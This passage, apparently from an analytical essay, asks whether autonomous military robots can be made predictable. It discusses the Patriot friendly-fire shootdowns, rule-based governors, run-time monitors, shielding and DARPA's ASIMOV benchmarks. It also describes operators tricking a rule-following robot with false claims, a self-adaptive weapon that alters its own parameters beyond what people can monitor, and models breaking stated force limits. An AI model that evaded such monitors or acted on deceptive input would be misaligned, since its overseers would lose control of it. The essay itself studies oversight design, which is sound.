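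The best reply to all this is that detectors seldom make their mistakes at random. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 encounters take place in smoke, and that all 6.5 surprises happen there. The robot then surprises its planner about one time in three in smoke and never in clear air. A commander who knows this doesn't need a perfect detector. He can keep the robot out of smoke, or lock its gun there and use the robot only for rescue.

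To find that out, testers would need scenes as messy as those a weapons reviewer should ask for, including real and faked surrenders. Surrender is especially hard to judge because it can depend on a whole group. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley discusses a column of enemy soldiers who have all laid down their arms and are waving white flags. An attacker must accept their surrender but, according to Cogley, has no duty to stop firing on a unit if only some of its soldiers are giving up. Those who have clearly surrendered are still *hors de combat*, so the attacker may not aim at them. The robot would therefore need to judge correctly whether each soldier in the column had surrendered.

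### A robot among soda cans

Briggs uses a very simple moral rule to illustrate a further difficulty. A robot stands in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans, and its only rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. It has data on who owns each colour. When the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else, it refuses. He then tells it to stand in front of the red tower and go straight ahead, and it drives through the cans.

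Nobody had programmed the robot to infer that it would destroy a tower by driving forward into it. A programmer could add that inference, but would need others because the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it, and still more if the robot can also throw things. Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the *frame problem*. Daniel Dennett's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, is the puzzle of how a creature with many beliefs can update them as it acts so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". Trying to work out every consequence doesn't solve the problem, because the robot could still be calculating when it needs to move.

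A rescue robot could break a rule against harming its own side in the same way. As it backs towards cover, towing a casualty, its tracks might dislodge the rubble that a second soldier is sheltering behind. The rule wouldn't prevent this if nobody had programmed the robot to recognise that rubble can be holding something up.

People can also give the robot false information. Briggs imagines a version that believes whatever its operator says, and he tricks it by saying that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The next version trusts its own sensors over the operator, and he tricks it by claiming that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has ordered something forbidden. It resists every trick, but ordinary users can't work with it. When one of them forgets which tower is whose, the robot ignores his explanation.

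A wounded soldier might shout that he is fine and that the robot should go after the enemy. He could be right, or he could be in shock. An enemy who speaks his language could also shout it. A robot that always or never believed such shouts would be predictable, but it would sometimes act against its own side's interests. Briggs concludes that a robot needs some ability to infer what people believe and intend, which is much harder to write down than a rule about soda cans.

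Some written rules also make a robot's conduct depend on its past. Briggs describes a counter representing "guilt" that Arkin proposed adding to his governor. The robot raises the counter when it learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, and from then on it behaves more cautiously. Caution seems sensible after a mistake, but it means that two robots with identical rules could respond differently to the same enemy because one of them shot a bystander last week. To predict what a robot will do, a soldier would have to know its history as well as its rules.

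### The Tornado over Kuwait

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how written rules can interact in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system classified objects its radar detected by criteria that people had written, and its crews had to act quickly on the result. It did not have to choose between rescuing a soldier and attacking an enemy.

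The batteries were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado bomber returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer compared its flight path with the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired,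 killing both men in the Tornado.

The battery's crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Tornado's crew had also followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft.

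The RAF board identified eight contributory factors, and several of them mattered only in combination. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and its crew could use the procedure for failed IFF only if they knew about the failure. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it didn't have the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft were also using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the wider air traffic. The people who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and missile range.

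An engineer who had read the classification criteria could have worked out that the system might classify a descending aircraft whose IFF wasn't working as a missile. To predict that this battery would fire at this aircraft, the engineer would also have had to know about the power failure, the missing codes and the delayed equipment, and nobody knew all of that beforehand.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to discover the mistake, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

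### What the crews expected

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human side of the shootdowns and found that the crews had been confident in the system for poor reasons. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but its developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and the culture around Patriot encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills".

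So the crews did know what to expect from their machine, and for most of the war they were right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, explains why this was not enough. During the 30 days of fighting, the batteries faced nine threatening ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. They mistakenly shot down only two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. But US batteries fired on just 11 targets in all, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. The robot in the quiet area has the same problem, because real threats are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms accounts for many of its attacks.

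The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, a later and more personal account, Hawley (2017) relies on an engineer's remark to trace the automatic mode's control logic to Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a lot of risk because the alternative was a nuclear strike. The same logic was much less suitable at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are harder to tell apart.

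### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then track a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming missile. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself and brought down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

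In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at a missile track, and a launcher on standby does not. Both rules were simple, and the officer could probably have recited them. The standby rule was there to make the system safer, but because of it, ordering a launcher to get ready also ordered it to fire. A patrol leader who keeps his robot's gun locked until he says "ready" could make the same mistake if he says it when he only wants the robot to prepare.

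Official and expert accounts of this shootdown don't fully agree. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account of the order a little better, but doesn't establish what the radar had detected.

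According to Central Command, the matching reports made the operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Agreement between observers is good evidence only when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the rescue robot attacks only when two separate checks both report a threat. If their errors are independent, mistaken attacks fall from 3.5 to fewer than 0.2 per 100 encounters, while missed threats rise from 3 to 5.7. Bystanders benefit greatly, but total surprises fall only from 6.5 to about 5.9. If both checks use the same camera in the same smoke, the second may mostly repeat the first's errors, and the patrol will trust the result more than it should.

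### What changed afterwards

The officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the U.S. Army listed satellite radio links between Patriot battalions and higher headquarters, and software that better classified objects in the air. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

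After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. No Patriot fired again in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The order made the batteries much easier to predict, but Hawley thought it effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission.

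The technical fixes were slower to work. In 2006 the Army tested a software version meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reported that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, though he also thought the test crews' poor training had undermined the results. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley thought it had still not given them enough training.

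Giving a person the decision does not remove the problem either. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* misidentified two American Super Hornets and fired missiles at them, hitting one. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' view that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Patriot inquiries mostly found that people had followed their rules and trusted a machine too much, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators faulted the captain's judgement, which his own side's pilots had not been able to predict.

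### Can anyone write the whole rule?

Jerry Kaplan remarked that written rules will be incomplete. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser went further, arguing that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. They applied this argument to autonomous weapons because, according to Cogley, they hold that robots will only ever follow pre-programmed rules and "cannot appreciate reasons".

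The general argument is roughly that a wise person's judgement responds to whatever matters in a situation, and nobody can list beforehand everything that might matter. Any finite set of rules will therefore give the wrong answer in some case where a wise person would recognise the error. A machine that can only apply its rules will act wrongly in that case and won't be able to detect the mistake.

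Suppose the casualty will die within minutes whatever anyone does, and the fleeing enemy is carrying the only map of a minefield that the rest of the patrol must cross. The enemy isn't an active threat, so under the rule the robot goes to the casualty. Many officers would want it to go after the map. They could add an exception for maps, but it wouldn't cover an enemy who has the same information on his phone or in his head.

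Cogley replies that this picture of robots is out of date. He points to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It learned to recognise what matters in a position without anyone writing all of it down as rules. He suggests that engineers could similarly train a network on battlefield recordings and simulations, with people scoring the possible actions as morally better or worse. The idea comes from Noah Goodall's proposal for how self-driving cars should handle crashes. Such a robot would need moral ability only in its own field, so it would have to tell combatants from noncombatants but not students from professors.

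This may answer the philosophers, but it does not help advocates of written rules. Cogley agrees that a static, rule-following program could not cope with human situations, including war. His robot does better because it learns, but what it has learned is harder to interpret. He also accepts that such robots are a long way off and that people will disagree about the scores.

Charisi and colleagues offer more support for rule-based methods, which they think work best in limited fields where designers can predict the context. The designers choose the ethical theory before they build the system and don't change it afterwards, so they can verify the system before anyone uses it. But a machine can apply a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with a single clear interpretation. "Active threat" would have to become something like "has fired within the last ten seconds", even though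 soldiers mean more by the term.

The argument applies to the soldier-or-enemy choice because, although the robot has only two options, almost anything could be a good reason for choosing one over the other, as the map shows, so the field isn't limited. This casts doubt on whether the robot's choice will be right, but even a rule as short as "always go to the casualty" settles what the robot will do in every encounter. Sometimes the result will be terrible, but Boer Deng asked only to know what the robot would do, and a crude rule can meet that demand even if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right about morality.

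Armies will want better rules than that, but improving the rules usually makes the robot harder to predict. Each exception adds a fact that the robot has to perceive. If it perceives each fact correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all the facts right in 98% of encounters under a rule with one condition, but in only about 82% under a rule with ten. Not every error would change the robot's choice, so the real loss of predictability would be smaller. But soldiers would also have to remember all ten conditions, and a wounded soldier probably won't. An army could instead add a general exception, "unless this would clearly be wrong", but the robot would then need the judgement that the rules were meant to replace.

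### Finding the fault

Advocates of rules can concede much of this and still prefer them, because people who know the rule can work out what went wrong. In the Tornado case, the RAF board found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Somebody could then write narrower criteria, and others could read and test them. If the classifier had been a neural network, the board might have learned only that it had misclassified this aircraft, and retraining it to recognise descending Tornados could have changed its response to other things.

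A robot's written rule makes a similar investigation possible. Suppose the robot has left a casualty and attacked a farmer, and its log records what the detector reported. If the detector wrongly reported an active threat, engineers should work on the detector or keep the robot away from farmland. If it reported no threat and the robot attacked anyway, the program has a bug. If the farmer really had been shooting at the patrol, and people still think the robot should have gone to the casualty, they disagree with the rule and with the officer who approved it.

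An example that Cogley takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow shows why the distinction matters. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers despite their white flags. Cogley considers two explanations. The aircraft may have failed to recognise the surrender, or it may have recognised it and attacked because an earlier surrender had been a trick. With a written rule and a good log, an investigator could quickly tell which had happened. In a learned system, both might result from the same set of parameters.

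These advantages depend on record-keeping. The Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly why the 2003 incidents happened, even though they had the software's criteria. An army would have to make the robot store what it perceived, which rule it applied and its operators' settings, and then recover the robot after the fight.

Somebody also has to act on what the investigators find, and Patriot's history is discouraging. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning never reached the crews who needed it. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. An expert could therefore foresee this kind of failure eleven years ahead, though not which aircraft Patriot would hit.

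Narrowing the conditions of use also has a drawback. In the invented case, the army could prevent the surprises caused by the threat detector by ordering the robot to ignore it and go to the casualty every time. The planner would then know what the robot would do in all 100 encounters. But in 30 of them, instead of 3, the robot would drive out to a wounded man while an enemy could still shoot them both.

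## Can learning be kept within limits set in advance?

A trained robot may learn to wait until the gunfire stops, but it may also learn behavior its owners did not want. An army uses a hybrid system to try to get the flexibility of learning while still ruling out some conduct.

### The advice to the US Navy

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, compared "top-down" robots, which follow written rules, with "bottom-up" robots, which learn good conduct from experience.

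Lin and colleagues feared that a rule-bound robot might "simply do horrible things" when something happened that its programmers had not imagined. In their example, a robot has a rule against letting people come to harm. If it saw a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier, it would need a lot of background knowledge that is not in the rule to know that it should leave him alone.

Their criticism of learning closely fits Boer Deng's case. They argue that bottom-up systems work best with one clear goal and are less likely to produce a clear choice when there are several goals or the information is confusing or incomplete. A robot facing both a casualty and an enemy has two goals and probably poor information.

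They therefore recommended combining some written rules with machine learning. Ideally, the robot would have a character like a good soldier's, "fierce towards its enemies, helpful to its allies", and stable enough for officers to rely on. Nobody could build that in 2008, so for the time being they advised programming in the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and keeping the robot out of situations that its limited character could not handle.

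Lin and colleagues did not build or test a robot, so their recommendation is based on an analogy with how people acquire judgement. Their interim measure also doesn't settle whether a robot should save a soldier or attack an enemy when both are lawful. They focused on armed robots because these were more contentious, and set aside machines such as the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, which was meant to carry injured soldiers out of combat zones.

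In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) doubted that anyone could predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot would learn. They reasoned that people who could predict it would simply program it in. This argument overlooks the possibility of limiting a robot's behaviour without predicting it in detail. An engineer may not know a chess program's next move but still be certain that it will be legal, because another piece of software rejects illegal moves. An army could similarly hope for a robot whose conduct it cannot predict in detail but which never takes certain actions.

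### Restrictions that only tighten

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor works alongside the "guilt" counter that Briggs discussed, which changes the robot's behaviour after an attack goes wrong. Before attacking, the robot estimates the harm it will do to bystanders and property. Afterwards, it compares the estimate with the harm its sensors detect, and the counter rises if the harm was worse than expected. As the counter passes thresholds set beforehand, the software disables more of the robot's weapons, and at the maximum it disables them all.

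The component can only tighten restrictions. The counter does not fall during a mission, and nothing the robot learns from an attack can add a weapon or remove a prohibition. Each update therefore leaves the set of permitted attacks the same or makes it smaller. An officer who has read the initial limits knows every attack the robot could ever be permitted to make, unless people loosen those limits, for instance through the two-person override.

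He does not know how much of *P*₀ will be left when a soldier is hit. If the patrol is counting on the robot for covering fire, it is dangerous for the gun to be disabled unexpectedly, and an enemy could cause this on purpose by pushing bystanders into the robot's fire. The component also reacts only after someone has been harmed, and only if the sensors detect the harm.

### Telling a robot its limits

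Designers of robots that run on language models can write the limits into the instructions. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that includes tests of whether models keep to limits on a particular robot's force and reach. When the models had to consider those limits together with physics and camera images, every major model broke them at least 30% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an army would not accept a failure rate anywhere near 30% for "do not shoot through your own side", so it needs to enforce such limits from outside the model.

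### A monitor with a simple backup

A *run-time monitor* is software that watches a system in operation and overrides it when it is about to cross a set limit. On a rescue robot it could work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as driving forward at 4 metres a second.
2. The monitor predicts from the latest sensor data where the command would take the robot in the next fraction of a second.
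3. It compares the prediction with a written *safety condition*, for example that the robot must never run into a soldier.
4. The *switching logic* passes the command on if the robot could still avoid a collision after carrying it out. Otherwise it discards the command.
5. A *backup controller* then takes over. This is a program simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and here it just brakes.
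6. The learned controller gets control back once the robot has a comfortable margin again. Without that margin, the robot could flip between the two controllers, much as Winfield's robot dithered between two rescues.

In step 4, the monitor has to act while the robot still has room to stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 4 metres a second and can slow down by 2 metres a second every second. It needs 4 metres to stop. A reaction time of half a second adds 2 metres, and a possible error in the soldier's position adds 1 more, for a total of 7. In mud that halves the braking power, the total is 11 metres, so a monitor designed for dry ground would brake too late and the robot would hit the soldier.

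At 1 metre a second in the same mud, the robot needs only 2 metres to stop, so the monitor in effect makes it approach people slowly. But it would still never reach a casualty, because the last 2 metres are off limits. Somebody has to write an exception that lets the robot touch the person it has come to rescue, and then trust the software to distinguish that person from the medic beside him.

If sensor errors and braking stay within the assumed ranges and the monitor has no bugs, no command from the learned controller can break the limit, whatever the controller has learned. This partly addresses a concern in the literature. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adaptive weapons may alter their own operating parameters beyond what people can monitor. Because the monitor checks commands, nobody has to keep track of the parameters. The learned software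 must not be able to change the monitor, which could, for instance, run on a separate computer that the software cannot write to.

Combat pilots already fly with a monitor of this kind. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot. It has saved several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. The system works without information about what the pilot was trying to do, so a similar monitor can work with a neural network.

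### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

DARPA followed its AlphaDogfight Trials with flights in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA and the Air Force announced the results in April 2024.

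Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned programs, and the aircraft's control system could disconnect them automatically if they brought the aircraft close to its flight limits. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

This is good evidence that engineers can put learned software in charge of a fast, dangerous machine and keep it within limits. It is weaker evidence about how often the software would fail without those limits, because the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights and so were not testing one fixed system. The limits also concerned safe flying, so an aircraft could keep to all of them and still pick the wrong opponent. The tests did not examine that choice, or the choice between attacking and rescuing, because they involved only one opponent and no one to rescue.

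### Taking options off the list

In *shielding*, designers remove forbidden actions before the learner chooses. They start with a written safety rule and a simplified model of what each action could lead to. A program works backwards through the model and marks every situation from which the robot might be unable to avoid breaking the rule. During training and in use, the shield gives the learner only the actions that cannot lead to a marked situation. The learner picks the one it predicts will earn the most points and learns from the result as usual.

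Suppose a robot moves along a track of five squares. Square 5 is mined, and square 4 is a slippery slope that sends anything entering it into square 5. The program first marks square 5 as unsafe, then square 4, because no action there can prevent the slide. Square 3 is safe because the robot can stay put or reverse. The shield blocks it from moving forward from there, so the robot doesn't have to hit the mine to learn that the move is dangerous.

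If a wounded soldier lies on square 4, the same shield prevents the robot from rescuing him. Even if a designer offered a million points for saving him, the robot would not go, because "forward" is not on the list of allowed actions. If it has a clear shot at an enemy, it may attack because that is the option that remains. The army would then have put attack before rescue through a rule about mines, perhaps without anyone noticing.

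The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the slope starts half a square earlier than the map shows, the shield will let the robot drive onto it. A shield that allows for everything people might do would never let the robot fire, since a soldier might always stand up in front of the gun. Designers can allow a small risk at each decision instead, but these risks add up. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of breaking it at least once in 50 decisions is about 40%.

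A robot that has always trained behind a shield also never learns that the forbidden actions are bad. If a technician turns the shield off, for instance to let the robot cross a cleared minefield, it could do almost anything outside the old limits.

### A learned judge for robot arms

Some designers reverse the arrangement and let a learned model do the checking. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built such a governor for robot arms. It reads a written description of a task. A small language model, which they had trained on everyday examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. A formula turns this into a risk score:

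*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U*, the model's uncertainty, is 1 minus the larger of its two probabilities, and *V* is their variance. If *R* is below a threshold set beforehand, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

With only two labels, safe and unsafe, *R* always rises when *p* rises, so *U* and *V* never change which of two tasks ranks as riskier. A threshold on *p* alone would have produced the same decisions.

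On test cases, the model passed 1,173 acceptable tasks and flagged 866 unsafe ones, but it wrongly flagged 324 acceptable tasks and missed 419 unsafe ones. It was right about 73% of the time but missed almost a third of the unsafe tasks. A conservative safety filter, as Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor, should raise more false alarms and miss fewer unsafe tasks. During training, the model's error on new examples tripled, from about 0.55 to 1.75, while its error on the training examples fell almost to zero. This usually means that a model is memorising its examples.

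The governor is also far from ready for combat. The tests used written descriptions of simulated tasks, with no cameras or physical arm. Its safe pose makes sense in a factory, where a robot arm is usually no longer dangerous once it stops moving. But a robot that stops on a battlefield leaves the casualty in the open, where the enemy can still shoot him.

### What the limits leave open

The same problem affects a monitor on the rescue robot's gun. Suppose it enforces the limit "never fire with a friendly soldier in the line of fire", and its backup is to hold fire. The gun might take a fifth of a second to fire after the check, and the bullet takes about an eighth of a second to reach an enemy 100 metres away. A running soldier can cover 1.6 metres in that total time. If the software's estimate of the soldier's position may also be off by a metre, the monitor must keep the line of fire clear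 for 2.6 metres on each side.

If the enemy is beyond the wounded soldier, the soldier may well be in that strip, and the monitor would block the shot every time. Like Arkin's governor, the monitor would not start a rescue. The learned controller might go to the wounded soldier or drive 20 metres to the left for a clear shot, and the limit would allow both.

Limits can still settle the robot's choice in a good share of encounters. Suppose the gun monitor blocks the shot in 40 of 100 encounters, a shield rules out the route to the casualty in 20, and the two events are independent.

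| What the limits allow | Encounters out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Rescue or attack | 48 |
| Rescue only | 32 |
| Attack only | 12 |
| Neither | 8 |

In 44 of 100 encounters, only one of the two options is left. In 8, the robot can do neither, and somebody should decide beforehand whether it waits, retreats or calls for help. In the other 48, the army still has to write a precedence order, set a weight or let the robot learn which task comes first. If the army chooses learning, and the patrol can guess the learned choice nine times out of ten, the robot will surprise the patrol in about 5 of the 100 encounters, which a written precedence order would prevent.

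The limits can also cause surprises. The casualty cannot see the strip the monitor is keeping clear, so he may not understand why the robot has stopped firing.

### Three thousand clean trials

Where the army lets the robot learn the choice, it can test how often the result differs from what the patrol expects. Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject is

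*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,750 trials in total, with no other failures, to show the same.

The battalion with 20 encounters in a campaign would need fewer trials. For a 95% chance that all 20 go as expected, the robot may fail in no more than about 0.26% of encounters, and showing this takes around 1,170 trials without a failure. If the robot passed, its soldiers would have good reason to rely on its choices, even if nobody could explain them. This is the best reply to the claim that only written rules can make a robot predictable.

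But the trials must resemble the encounters the robot will meet. If only 30 of 3,000 trials take place in smoke, the upper bound for smoke is about 10%. If testers run 30 scenes 100 times each, and the robot's success depends mainly on the scene, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. An enemy makes this worse because once he finds a scene in which the robot fails, he will try to recreate it.

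At 20 minutes each, 3,000 field trials would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Simulated trials are far quicker, but they only show how the robot behaves in the simulator. Even if all 21 flights of the X-62A had been free of failures and the software had stayed the same, they would give an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate.

Retraining weakens the evidence because the old trials tested a different system. Engineers may have reason to think that a small update has changed little, but the formula doesn't account for that. A hybrid system reduces this problem because the proof that its monitor works remains valid after the learned part changes, provided the monitor stays the same and the proof's assumptions still hold. The army then mainly has to repeat the tests of what the robot does within its limits, including which task it puts first.

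### Measuring ethical difficulty

A clean record in easy scenes is weak evidence of how a system will perform in hard ones. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which is separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name, aims to measure how ethically difficult a use of an autonomous weapon is and how ready a particular system is for that use. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out two phases over 24 months. In the first, evaluators would check how many kinds of case a benchmark covers and how much its scores shift when a scene changes slightly. In the second, they would check how far designers can simplify the benchmark while keeping 90% of that coverage.

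DARPA's ASIMOV programme builds no weapons. In December 2024, DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024). The official summary, *ASIMOV*, gives the programme's aims but no results, so the evidence so far comes from researchers with links to the contractors.

Kitware, a software company, won one of the contracts, worth $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Kitware's lead researcher and several of its partners also worked on. The paper credits DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but the paper very probably comes from that programme.

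REBAR breaks down five Pentagon principles, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things a simulator can record. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. A system that passes a test scores that test's difficulty. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a drone that finds a vehicle through thick fog at noon scores low because the light is good. The benchmark also reports the share of tests passed as a confidence figure.

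Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of a scene. The drone was good at recognising objects and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenes, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

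In another demonstration, changing only the order of the drone's priorities changed how it searched and how it approached its targets. An army could test the rescue robot the same way, by swapping "casualty" and "enemy" in its priorities and checking whether its behavior changes as expected. The simulator can also give a system perfect object detections, which would help testers tell a bad choice from a perception error.

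A system's REBAR score can rise when it does worse, because REBAR leaves failed tests out of the score and lowers only the confidence. In the paper's example, a system passes three tests of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 and scores 30, the lowest of them. On a second run it fails the first test, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence drops from 100% to 67%. An officer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse run. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a safer arrangement in which a combat system must meet each of five criteria separately, so that a strong result on one cannot hide a failure on another.

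ASIMOV's call also includes the question of how designers would weight different measures against one another. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) shows how much the weighting matters. The three researchers work at the University of New South Wales, another of the seven contractors, and their paper acknowledges Pentagon money, again without naming ASIMOV. They used invented data to compare two scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scored 15 for protecting its own force and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. They then derived the weights in three ways.

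| Source of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Preferred scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | First |
| Gap between those results and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | Second |
| Comparison between the two measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | First |

The preference flips when the weight on force protection falls below 6/13, or about 0.46. The method in the second row gives more weight to whichever measure departs further from the expert's estimates, so the 0.93 doesn't mean that the expert cared most about proportionality. The first method uses a formula from Akay and colleagues, who argue that a measure should count for less if it varies by similar amounts under every option, but the formula gives such a measure more weight.

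They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could run the simulations itself, work out the weights and then decide whether to fire. If the rescue robot did this, an officer could read its formula before the mission but not the weight on the wounded soldier, which the robot would calculate only after finding him.
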